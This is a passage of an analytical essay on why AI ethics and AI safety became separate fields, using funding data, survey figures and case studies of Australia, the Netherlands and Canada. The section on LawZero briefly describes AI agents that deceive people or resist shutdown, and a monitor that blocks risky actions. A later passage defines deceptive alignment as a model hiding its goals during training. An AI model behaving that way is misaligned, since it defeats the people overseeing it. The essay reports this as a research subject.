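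Gebru and Torres argue that these movements motivated the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the summary on DAIR's page for *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace that goal to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Silva explains that the link comes partly from eugenicist ideas about IQ and intelligence. Gebru and Torres believe that racist and ableist attitudes are still widespread among people who want AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

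Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, in an abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Engineers can test a system with a specific use, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it should do. Gebru and Torres say that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined use. If they are right, researchers cannot make AGI safe, and the sensible course is not to build it.

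The argument would explain why safety donors, lab founders and safety researchers get on so well, since they would all have learned from the same sources. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces the people who are enthusiastic about AI and the people who fear it to the same intellectual origins. The argument would also explain why some ethics researchers refuse to cooperate, because it is much harder to work with a movement they think descends from eugenics than to compromise with colleagues who have different priorities.

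The "Anglo-American" part fits the movement's geography less well. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s but traces some of its roots to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Bostrom, perhaps its best-known philosopher, is Swedish.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of the argument, agreeing that people in Silicon Valley who seem to be opponents often share premises. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths, but both believe that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology and that human minds aren't special. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little, although a medieval peasant would notice that both want citizens to elect their leaders.

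But Brennan denies that the seven movements form one ideology. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to settle space or become "posthuman". Brennan also thinks that many of the views that alarm Torres are thought experiments of a kind moral philosophers often discuss, and that hardly anyone acts on them. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change.

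A calculation supports Brennan. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next 30 years, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now alive is 800 million. Anyone who believes the 10% has an overwhelming reason to act, even if they give no weight to people who haven't been born. Oxford's moral philosophy may therefore have mattered less to the split than the forecast did, which is close to what Bristow and colleagues think. But Brennan underrates the philosophy a little, because the two traditions differ on whether to trust such a forecast without any documented cases.

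### American and European politics

Political culture could also have kept the two fields closer together in Europe. In *How Ethics Diverges between American and European AI*, Brusseau (2025) describes an American belief that more innovation will solve the problems innovation causes, and a European belief that developers should first show that a system is safe. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that sells hiring software has to pass one assessment covering data quality, fairness, transparency and human oversight. In the American approach, people mostly raise problems after a product is released, and each group can raise its own concerns.

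The contrast may help explain why European officials liked a single label, but it does not explain the split very well. Brusseau writes about attitudes to innovation, and neither American field shares the attitude he calls American. Gebru wants "slow AI" and Yudkowsky wants a halt, so both would be closer to the attitude he calls European. The comparison also leaves out Britain, whose safety field is the second largest.

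### Where effective altruists live

If ideas caused the split, it should matter where people hold them. The best evidence is Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, which reports where the effective altruists who responded live, though many effective altruists don't work on AI. The last column of the table shows each country's share of respondents divided by its approximate population, relative to the United States.

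| Country | Share of respondents | Population | Respondents per head (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 340 million | 1.0 |
| Britain | 13.5% | 69 million | 1.9 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 84 million | 0.8 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 18 million | 3.2 |
| Australia | 3.9% | 27 million | 1.4 |

Just under half of the respondents live in the United States or Britain, 32% elsewhere in Europe, and 20% in the rest of the world. The United States and Britain have a much larger share of safety funding, and all 16 of the safety grantees counted earlier are in one or the other. Effective altruism has spread much more widely than the organisations its donors fund.

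The 2,078 respondents are not a random sample. Less committed people probably skip the survey, and a keen local organiser can inflate the figure for a small country. About 69% of respondents were men, 75% were white and 70% placed themselves on the political left. Their average age was 32. Critics in AI ethics describe safety researchers as a group of highly educated white men, and the survey partly supports this description, at least for effective altruists. White respondents are also the overwhelming majority in most European countries, so race doesn't set the American and British members apart.

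### Australia

Australia is a useful test because it shares a language and much of its culture with the United States and Britain, but has no frontier lab and attracts little of the donors' money. It also supplied some of the ideas through Peter Singer, who comes from Melbourne, and Toby Ord, also from Melbourne, who helped found effective altruism at Oxford. If ideas were enough to cause the split, Australia should have developed both fields and the quarrel between them.

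Australia's AI ethics field is well established and depends largely on public money. The Australian Research Council funds a national centre on automated decision-making and society, which brings together lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists from several universities. The government's voluntary AI ethics principles of 2019 list fairness alongside reliability and safety, as the European guidelines had done a few months earlier.

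Australia's safety research field is older than its size suggests, but its best-known graduates left the country. At the Australian National University, Marcus Hutter worked on the mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent. Jan Leike, one of his doctoral students, worked at DeepMind in London and later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. People who stayed had few organisations to join. Good Ancestors, a charity close to effective altruism, campaigns on catastrophic risks, and the government announced an AI Safety Institute only in November 2025.

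Some Australians do work on both sets of problems. A university, the national science agency and an insurance company set up the Gradient Institute in Sydney, which started with fairness in automated decisions and has since studied the risks of several AI agents acting together. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who was then at the Australian National University, helped to organise FAccT and also writes about AI safety. He and Alondra Nelson criticised the safety field as a "near-monoculture", a phrase that Campos and Schiff repeat.

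Australians had the same books and much the same law, but they did not build two separate sets of institutions on the American scale. This is evidence that ideas alone were not enough to cause the split. It doesn't show that public money kept the fields together, because Australia may have had too few safety researchers for a split.

### The Netherlands

English-language ideas should also reach the Netherlands easily. Dutch researchers publish mostly in English, and effective altruists are about three times as common there as in the United States, relative to population. Elsey and Moss find signs that language affected when people got involved. Most writing on effective altruism is in English, and respondents in English-speaking countries tend to have been involved for longer. Dutch respondents are relatively old but joined relatively recently.

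The Dutch also had their own reason to care about AI ethics. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. People could see that this treatment was wrong without drawing on American civil-rights law or critical theory.

Safety ideas also reached the Netherlands, where PauseAI, a campaign to halt the training of the most powerful models, started in Utrecht in 2023. Volunteers with a website can start a campaign, but a research institute has to pay salaries for years. Although many people in the Netherlands share these ideas, the country has no safety institute as large as the well-known ones in Berkeley or London.

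### Why organisations formed in only a few places

British and American effective altruists have similar priorities. Elsey and Moss compared how strongly respondents favoured long-term causes, such as AI risk, over global health and similar causes. British respondents favoured long-term causes more than Americans did, but the average gap was only about 0.18, compared with a typical spread of about 1 within each country. A randomly chosen British respondent would favour long-term causes more strongly than a randomly chosen American one only about 55% of the time.

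Respondents' commitment varies much more by place. In Britain 41% are highly engaged, compared with 28% in the rest of Europe and 24% in the United States, and in Oxford 72% put themselves in the top category. About a third of British respondents moved there from another country.

Oxford offered institutional support as well as essays. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024) states that the British charity, formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, shared an office with the university's Global Priorities Institute. The charity also advised that institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and sometimes gave them grants.

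A rich donor in the country isn't enough either. Estonia has about 1.4 million people but supplied 1.9% of the survey's respondents, and Jaan Tallinn, who is from there, could have paid for a large institute. Most of his money went to groups in Berkeley and elsewhere abroad, where the researchers he wanted to support already worked. An Estonian student could read the same essays as a student at Oxford, but would have had to move to work with the people who wrote them.

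## Where the explanations predict different things

The split between AI ethics and AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area fits every explanation, because the safety donors, some of the ethics donors, the frontier labs and many of the people who developed the ideas are all there. London is nearly as hard to interpret. Evidence for one explanation over the others has to come from places or periods where only some of these groups were present.

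### Predictions for four situations

The explanations predict a split under different conditions. If safety donors alone caused it, private money for a separate safety field should be enough to produce a split. If two blocs of donors caused it, a split should require money on both sides. If the labs caused it, the fields should separate around a frontier lab, whoever the local donors are. If English-language ideas caused it, the fields should separate wherever researchers have taken up the rival arguments, and grants should only affect how many of them can make a living working on their side.

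| Explanation | Public money and strong research, few private donors | EA-funded group in a non-English-speaking country | Frontier labs but no such donors | Sudden loss of safety money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety donors alone | Little division | A separate safety community forms after the first grants | Little division | Division narrows as fellowships and non-profits close |
| Two donor blocs | Little division | The group works apart, but there is no organised quarrel unless ethics donors are active too | Little division | The safety side shrinks, the ethics side doesn't, and the quarrel fades |
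| Lab location | Little division unless there is a lab | The group stays small or moves closer to a lab | Clear division | Little change, because the labs keep hiring |
| Anglophone ideas | Division wherever researchers follow the English-language debate | Division was there before the grants | Little division unless the ideas have arrived | The same disagreements, with fewer people paid to have them |

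A country with public funding and few private donors mainly tests the ideas explanation, because the other three predict little division between AI ethics and AI safety there. The test is strictest in an English-speaking country, if it has enough safety researchers for a split to occur. Australia may not have enough.

A fair test would also have to classify countries by what their research funding calls covered, not just by whether the government paid. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites an analysis of two decades of European Union research funding, which found that less than a third of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Most of the calls therefore never used the label that is supposed to have kept the fields together.

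The order of events is the most useful evidence for a funded group abroad, because grants have dates. If the founders often wrote papers with ethics researchers before the first grant and stopped afterwards, that supports the donor explanations. If they had never written together, the grant can't have separated them.

Only the lab explanation clearly predicts a split in a country with labs but no safety donors, so such a country is the best test of it. Defenders of the lab explanation could reply that only labs whose founders worry about catastrophe count, but then it would be hard to distinguish from the explanation based on ideas.

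A sudden loss of safety money can help show whether funding caused the split only if nobody replaces the money and nothing else changes at the same time. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund met neither condition. Any effect on co-authorship might also take two or three years to appear, because people who lose a grant keep their friends and finish their papers.

The two-bloc explanation also needs a rule for which donors belong to the ethics bloc. The McGovern Foundation, for example, committed $73.5 million to "AI for humanity" across 144 organisations, an average of about $510,000 each. Many small grants probably do less to build a separate community than repeated large grants to a few institutes, even if the totals are similar.

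### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that donors caused the split could mean any of three things:

- **Money created the split.** Without the donors, people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about discrimination would have worked in one field.
- **Money enlarged the split.** There would have been two groups anyway, but the safety group would have been smaller and would have had more contact with ethics researchers.
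- **Money decided where the split became visible.** Researchers in many countries disagree about the same things, but only in a few places did donors pay for the organisations that turned the disagreement into a public quarrel.

The claim that money created the split is the easiest to refute. If the fields separated in even one country without private donors, that would show donors aren't necessary for a split, though they could still have caused the one in the United States. If money only widened the split, the division should grow as funding increases and shrink when funding goes away. Early differences between the fields would be consistent with this explanation.

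The claim about visibility requires a different kind of evidence, because it concerns what people think as well as whom they work with. To support the claim, a survey would have to find that researchers in countries with few donors disagree about as much as those in Britain and the United States, but have fewer organisations on either side. Supporters of the ideas explanation could accept this claim, since it still allows that ideas caused the disagreement.

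### Common causes

Even if the split were widest in the countries with the most AI safety funding, the funding might not be the cause. A rich software industry, for example, could increase both the funding and the division, because it produces billionaires who give money away and companies that build advanced AI.

Progress in AI is another possible explanation. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics and AI safety both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems, and the same progress probably attracted some of the donors.

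Political institutions are a less obvious candidate. In *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) studied climate policy in nine countries by asking 551 organisations which others they regularly worked with and what they thought about disputed questions. In majoritarian democracies, where one party can often govern alone, organisations mostly worked with others who agreed with them. They worked more with those who disagreed with them in consensus democracies, where parties have to share power.

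The nine countries in the study did not include Britain or the United States. But Britain is a standard example of a majoritarian democracy, and the United States has two dominant parties, although its federal system makes it a mixed case. If countries like these also leave more to private foundations, they would tend to have both large donors and hostile camps, even if neither caused the other. The study covered climate organisations, not AI researchers, so this is only a possibility.

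### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this table are invented. Funding is in millions of dollars a year, and division runs from 0 (the fields mix freely) to 100 (they don't mix at all).

| Country | Frontier lab? | Safety funding | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | 30 |
| B | No | 10 | 20 |
| C | Yes | 20 | 60 |
| D | No | 30 | 20 |
| E | No | 40 | 30 |
| F | Yes | 40 | 70 |
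| G | Yes | 80 | 70 |
| H | Yes | 100 | 60 |

The four countries with the least funding (A to D) have an average division of 32.5 and the four with the most (E to H) average 57.5, which at first seems to support the funding explanation. The correlation between funding and division is 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

Among the countries without labs, A and B, which have little money, average 25 for division, and D and E, which have more, also average 25. Among the countries with labs, C and F average 65, and so do G and H. Within each group, the countries with more money are no more divided. E and F get the same amount, but F has a lab and is more than twice as divided. The original pattern appeared only because countries with labs tend to have both more money and more division.

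That would be good evidence for the lab explanation, but it would not entirely rule out an effect from donors. If donors helped start the labs, as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz did by investing early in Anthropic, then the labs would be one of the ways money caused the split, and comparing only countries that have labs would hide that part of the donors' effect. The statistics can't show whether the donors' money or the labs came first, so someone has to look at the history of each lab.

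The result is also fragile. If E scored 50 instead of 30, the better-funded pair without labs would average 35, compared with 25 for the less-funded pair, and funding would again seem to matter.

### Donors who choose existing groups

Donors rarely pick grantees at random. In *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found that American foundations favoured older environmental groups and groups that avoided protest. More than half of the grants went to the 20 leading recipients, and a third of those recipients had been among the leaders for over fifty years. Many well-funded groups were probably moderate before they received grants, so the fact that they were less militant than other groups doesn't show that the money made them so.

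AI safety has the same problem, and Peter Thiel's early support for MIRI is an example. Funded groups may be more separate from AI ethics than other groups even if the grants change nobody's behaviour.

But donors can also change a group they did not create. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) campaigned against lynching and mob violence in the early twentieth century. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the Garland Fund used its grants to move the NAACP towards school desegregation. The organisation was short of money, and its leaders had to choose between a donor's wishes and what they saw as the more urgent need. A safety institute with its own founders and views could have drifted away from ethics in the same way. Researchers could begin to test this by comparing the institute's published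 plans before and after its largest grants.

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. If a fund supports applications that score above a cut-off, people just above and just below it should be similar in most ways except for the grant. If those who got the money went on to write with far fewer ethics researchers than those who missed out, the money probably caused the difference. The funders have the records, but they would need to protect the privacy of the people they rejected.

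### Too few countries

Only a few countries have many researchers in both fields, so a comparison between countries could depend heavily on one or two cases. In Satoh and colleagues' study of climate organisations, the effect of political institutions on cooperation weakened when Finland or South Korea was left out. Japan didn't fit the pattern at all, because it is a consensus democracy whose climate organisations worked mostly with like-minded partners. Although the study covered 551 organisations, it could compare only nine sets of national institutions.

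Studying a few countries closely can partly make up for having so few to compare. If safety researchers left a country's universities soon after a particular fellowship opened, and say they left because of it, that is better evidence than adding another country to the comparison.

### A measure of division for one country

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how divided AI ethics and AI safety are in a country. Satoh, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila (2023) say in *The Advocacy Coalition Index* that inconsistent measures have also held back comparative research on political coalitions. Their index combines how similar people's beliefs are with how much they coordinate their actions, so that researchers can use the same method everywhere. They tried it on climate policy in Finland and Sweden.

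A workable measure for AI could have three parts: co-authorship, shared funders and joint statements.

Co-authorship is the easiest to count, but the raw share of collaborations within a field is misleading for most countries. In a country with nine ethics authors for every safety author, 82% of links would join two people from the same field even if everyone chose co-authors at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Roytburg and Miller found almost the same share, 83.1%, for two fields of similar size, where it does suggest separation.

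A better measure divides the number of links between the fields by the number expected from random pairing. A result of 1 means the fields mix freely, and 0 means they never collaborate. On this measure, Roytburg and Miller's figures give about 0.34, since about 17% of links crossed between the fields and chance would give about 50%.

Three adjustments would make the number fairer:

1. **Leave out the best-connected authors and calculate it again.** When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected of their 4,564 authors, the share of links within a field rose from 83.1% to 85.8%. In a country with 100 authors, losing two or three people could have as large an effect.
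2. **Compare countries on similar subjects.** Among the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the fields, none dealt with robustness against attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. A country that specialises in robustness will look divided even if its researchers get on well.
3. **Divide international papers between countries.** Gyevnár works in Pittsburgh, and Kasirzadeh has posts in Pittsburgh and at Google DeepMind in London, so their paper might count as three quarters American and one quarter British.

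Data for the second part, shared funders, would come from paper acknowledgements and grant lists. For each funder that has supported at least five papers in the country, one could check whether it has funded both ethics and safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper acknowledges British public research funding, an institute at Carnegie Mellon and the private funder Schmidt Sciences, so one paper can connect several kinds of funder.

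A test of the funding explanation should not count separate funders as a sign of division. Otherwise, countries with separate funders will look more divided by definition, and the test will seem to confirm the explanation whatever researchers do.

One could count how many open letters and replies to government consultations on AI over five years had signatories from organisations in both fields. This would cover campaigners and institutes that publish few papers, but the measure should count for less than co-authorship because signing a letter takes less effort than writing a paper with someone. Asking the organisations directly about their partners and beliefs, as the study of nine countries did, would take more work. Response rates in that study ranged from 45% in Australia to 91% in Ireland, so some countries' results would be much more reliable than others.

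A country with fewer than, say, 30 authors in either field should get no score, because a single collaboration might decide its rank. The first trial should be in the United States, where most people agree there is a split, to see whether the measure can detect it.

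## Canada as a test

Canada had some of the world's best-known AI scientists and public money to support them long before safety donors took an interest in the country. Geoffrey Hinton worked in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton. Most Canadian researchers publish in English and follow the same debates as Americans, but Montréal, one of the largest centres of AI research, is mainly French-speaking.

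No Canadian company trains models on the scale of the frontier labs in San Francisco and London. The closest is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. Aidan Gomez and two colleagues started it in 2019. For most of the past decade, Canada had strong research and public money but no large lab and few private donors. Only the explanation based on English-language ideas predicts a clear split between AI ethics and AI safety in such a country.

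### Public programmes

Canada was the first country to adopt a national AI strategy, according to CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), which has helped run it since 2017. Canada has three national AI institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton), and CIFAR also supports research chairs at universities. Bengio holds one of these chairs, as does Wenhu Chen, who is working on bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin.

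Québec concentrated on the social side. The Université de Montréal led the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, published in December 2018 after public workshops. Most of its ten principles, such as equity, privacy and democratic participation, belong to AI ethics. The closest to AI safety is prudence, under which developers should anticipate harm. Québec's public research funds support OBVIA, a network of researchers centred on Université Laval that studies how AI affects society. IVADO, a Montréal consortium for data science and AI, won a large federal grant in 2016. Bengio was for years the scientific director of both IVADO and Mila.

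One of the main private gifts also funded research on a broad subject. In 2019 the business couple Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman funded what became the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto. Its first director, Gillian Hadfield, is a legal scholar and economist who works on AI alignment and has advised OpenAI. A British or American institute on the social effects of technology would have been less likely to appoint her.

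The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million. CIFAR received C$27 million of this for research that academics propose, and the National Research Council leads projects that the government chooses. The CIFAR programme has two directors, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and the health-law scholar Catherine Régis. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey 2025) reports that the directors planned to start with known and emerging risks, including misinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination, and leave extinction for later. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects, a standard concern in AI ethics, so the programme did not cover everything that either field might have wanted.

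The programme's awards so far include these:

| Announced | Award | Amount | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst Grants | C$1 million | Alignment, attacks on models, misinformation, privacy, automated laboratories |
| July 2025 | Contribution to Britain's Alignment Project | C$1 million | Alignment |
| November 2025 | Two "Solution Networks" | C$1.4 million | Fake evidence in court, bias against Nigerian Pidgin |
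| March 2026 | Eight projects in the social sciences and humanities | over C$1 million | Persuasion, Indigenous governance, certification, trust in chatbots |

These awards total about C$4.4 million, or 16% of the C$27 million. The government and CIFAR call all of it AI safety, in the broad sense that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer. European officials made "trustworthy AI" acceptable to everyone partly by leaving out loss of control, whereas Canadian officials extended "safety" to include much of AI ethics.

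CIFAR's AI safety work includes a project on Nigerian Pidgin that would be ordinary fairness research at FAccT, which shows how broadly CIFAR defines safety. Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that more than 140 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, and that language models trained on standard English often mistake it for abuse. A social media company that relies on such a model may censor people for writing normally. The team is building tests for this with volunteers in Nigeria.

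For the 2026 awards, CIFAR changed who could lead a project. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. A computer scientist who wanted funding had to find one of them to work under, which is a much stronger incentive than a list of desirable topics.

### Safety donors and Mila

In July 2017, the same year as the national strategy, Open Philanthropy granted $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila. Of this, $1.6 million went to Bengio and his co-investigators, and $800,000 went to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University.

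Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in the people who passed through Bengio's lab. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time there before moving to other universities or companies. The foundation hoped that his students would talk to its advisers and other grantees about which safety research was worth doing. It left Bengio free to change his projects, although some of its advisers had doubts about his plans. But it said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on work it did not find promising. This was field-building, as in Berkeley, but the students stayed in an ordinary university department.

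The grant could not have had much influence on Mila as a whole. Open Philanthropy thought the institute was already fairly well-funded, and gave Bengio the full $400,000 a year that he said he could usefully spend on safety. He would have remained one of the most prominent AI researchers in the world without it. The grant also did not commit its recipients to the safety field. Pineau, for example, went on to lead AI research at Meta and joined Cohere in 2025.

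Open Philanthropy later gave Mila $2 million over two years for AI safety research and $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI. It also put C$295,900 into a project that the Université de Montréal planned to carry out with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, on whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their interests would matter morally. Together with the 2017 grant, these grants come to about US$4.7 million, little more than 1% of Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2025.

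### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio helped write the Montréal Declaration and later became one of the most prominent people to warn that AI could cause human extinction. If donors' money had moved him from AI ethics to AI safety, his case would be an excellent example of the funding explanation.

| Date | Bengio's views and work | Money |
|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | Dismissive of AI risk, according to one person's memory | |
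| 2017 | Shares much of Open Philanthropy's outlook on safety | $2.4 million for Mila from Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | Montréal Declaration | The 2017 grant continues |
| 2023 | Starts a "new scientific direction", signs the pause letter and the extinction statement | |
| June 2025 | Launches LawZero, a safety non-profit | Nearly $30 million from donors |
| September 2026 | LawZero plans an office in Berlin | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany |

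The evidence for the earliest entry is thin. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 LessWrong discussion, someone recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" at a conference three years earlier, and thought that a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference had changed Bengio's mind. The thread also contains a rumour that David Krueger, then one of Bengio's students, was pushing for safety research at Mila. Krueger was helping 80,000 Hours bring people into the field.

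Bengio's interest in safety came before the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it had already found "significant overlap" between his perspective and its own. Donors may still have influenced him indirectly, because they supported the Future of Life Institute and his students could read LessWrong. A supporter of the ideas explanation would cite the same conference and the same student as evidence that arguments persuaded Bengio, and both explanations would be partly right.

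The larger change came six years after the grant. Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero* quotes Bengio as saying that he took his new direction in 2023, after recognising how fast private labs were moving towards artificial general intelligence. In between, he worked on the Declaration while holding safety funding, and evidently saw no need to choose between ethics and safety.

Geoffrey Hinton is a useful comparison because nobody has reported that a safety donor gave him a similar grant. He left Google in the spring of 2023 over his own fears about AI. Two of Canada's most famous AI scientists reached similar conclusions within months of each other, though only one is known to have received safety funding. This suggests that the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did more to change their minds than money did.

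Donors made a bigger difference to what Bengio could do afterwards. In June 2025 the CIFAR programme gave him C$100,000 for a year. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the project as training a model to find the hidden reasons behind what people say, and using it as a check on AI agents. LawZero, which does closely related work, started the same month with roughly 400 times as much funding.

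### LawZero

LawZero's "Scientist AI" project is clearly AI safety in the narrow sense. Its researchers want to build a system that predicts what is true without goals of its own. An AI agent may deceive people or resist being shut down if that would help it finish a task, but a system that only estimates probabilities should have no such motive. An operator could use Scientist AI to estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

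*New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that LawZero launched with 15 researchers and names Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its donors. Most of this money came from outside Canada. LawZero thanks Tallinn for gifts made through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the American arm of Founders Pledge, so classifying donations by the donor's legal home would count Estonian money in Montréal as American. A grant from the Gates Foundation then brought the total to over US$35 million.

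Governments followed philanthropists in supporting AI safety. In February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced a letter of intent to back LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Bengio's team hoped to grow to more than 200 people, about a third of the number the LessWrong tally counted in technical AI safety worldwide.

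In September Canada and Germany together promised LawZero up to C$300 million. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, Canada will give C$150 million and Germany €100 million (more than C$160 million). These sums slightly exceed the total, presumably because of rounding. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing centre in Canada.

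If the governments pay in full, they will have given about six times as much as the philanthropists had by the time of the Gates grant. That fits poorly with LawZero's reason for being a non-profit, which was to be "insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It also fits poorly with the claim that public money keeps AI ethics and AI safety together, because Canada's share alone is three times the C$50 million it used to launch its AI Safety Institute, and is for a single organisation that works on controlling advanced AI.

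The ministers justified the spending partly on industrial grounds. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes a February agreement between the two countries to cooperate on advanced technology. In September both ministers presented LawZero as a way to make their countries less dependent on foreign AI. Germany's minister, Karsten Wildberger, also called it an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". That fear barely appeared in the European guidelines seven years earlier.

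The Canadian government might have paid for something like LawZero even if no philanthropist had funded it first, because Bengio had advised governments for years and had led the *International AI Safety Report*. But the philanthropists chose the subject and the form of the organisation, and the government then expanded what they had started. Coefficient and the US National Science Foundation followed a similar sequence.

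### How divided Canadian researchers are

Nobody has published a co-authorship measure for Canada, so the evidence comes from funded projects, staff and public arguments.

The funded projects are mixed evidence. In one of the 2026 projects, Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto want to give AI agents a better grasp of social norms and institutions, so that the agents reproduce fewer harmful biases. This is very close to a joint ethics and safety project. Another 2026 project, on misinformation, brings political scientists and psychologists together with Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI. Safety donors are still among FAR.AI's main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), so a researcher from the donors' network is working on a Canadian public grant with people from outside that network.

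But most of the work is in separate teams. CIFAR's announcements name 51 people on the 20 projects in the programme's three rounds of Canadian awards. Only one of them, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, is on more than one project, and neither of his projects is about loss of control. The descriptions of the first ten projects don't mention fairness or discrimination, which came in with the later rounds. The count leaves out postdoctoral researchers, and CIFAR may have preferred to spread its money among new people. Still, the programme looks rather like the separate work packages of a European consortium.

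The two sides can also use the same term for different problems. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes a project by Michael Inzlicht on "deceptive alignment", by which he means chatbots that pretend to care about patients and so win more trust than they deserve. Safety researchers usually use the term for a model that behaves well in training in order to hide different goals. Inzlicht is studying a present harm to people who use chatbots, and the safety term may help him find readers among safety researchers. It could equally lead each side to think that the other is studying its problem.

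AI ethics and AI safety in Canada share staff more than they share projects. Bengio led Mila while he worked on the Montréal Declaration, and Hadfield ran an institute on technology and society while she worked on alignment. BetaKit reports that many researchers at LawZero, which began at Mila, have ties there, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, helps to oversee LawZero. These are mostly senior people, though, and their students may be more specialised.

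Canada's main political dispute over AI concerned the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and it did not follow the line between AI ethics and AI safety. The government proposed the bill in 2022 to regulate "high-impact" systems. Bengio wanted Parliament to pass it quickly. Many rights groups and legal scholars wanted the government to withdraw or rewrite it, because officials had consulted few people outside industry and the bill covered harm to individuals but neglected harm to communities. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

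Some of the people who opposed Bengio over AIDA would fit into AI ethics, and they may well have distrusted his priorities. But they were objecting to the government's procedure and a weak bill. The bill's original text was not about extinction, so nobody could accuse it of neglecting present harms in favor of distant ones. The dispute was more like Metzinger's complaint about industry's influence in Brussels than the fight over the pause letter.

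The argument over existential risk was sharper, but one of the best-known sceptics, Aidan Gomez, ran an AI company, Cohere. In 2023, while Hinton and Bengio were warning about extinction, he said that talk of doomsday distracted people from more immediate dangers, such as misinformation. Ethics researchers make the same point, but they would not have seen Gomez as an ally, because his company sells AI systems.

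Canada seems less divided than the United States. This judgement is based on perhaps a few dozen prominent people and 20 small projects, and a count of papers could overturn it.

### Which explanations fit

Canada counts most against the strong version of the ideas explanation. Canadian researchers had the same books, forums and conferences as Americans, and some of them took up the same positions, yet they built no large institution devoted to AI safety alone until LawZero in 2025. Language doesn't seem to have mattered much within Canada. If English-language ideas were the cause, AI safety should have separated sooner in Toronto than in Montréal, but LawZero is in Montréal.

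The idea that safety donors caused the split fits Canada before 2025 fairly well, if the cause is what donors build and not simply how much they give. Open Philanthropy funded safety research at Mila from 2017 without creating a separate community there, because the money went to professors who already had students, colleagues and other grants. Spending the same $2.4 million on a fellowship outside the universities might have created one.

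Canada also fits the two-bloc version, since it had no strong group of ethics donors to oppose the safety donors. Governments funded most of its ethics research, and the Schwartz Reisman gift created an institute that worked on both sets of problems.

If the lab explanation is right, a country without a large frontier lab should have little division, and that is roughly what Canada had. The explanation does less well at accounting for why so much worry about catastrophe came from Montréal. But Bengio was reacting to what labs in other countries were doing, so the labs could have caused alarm among people who worked elsewhere.

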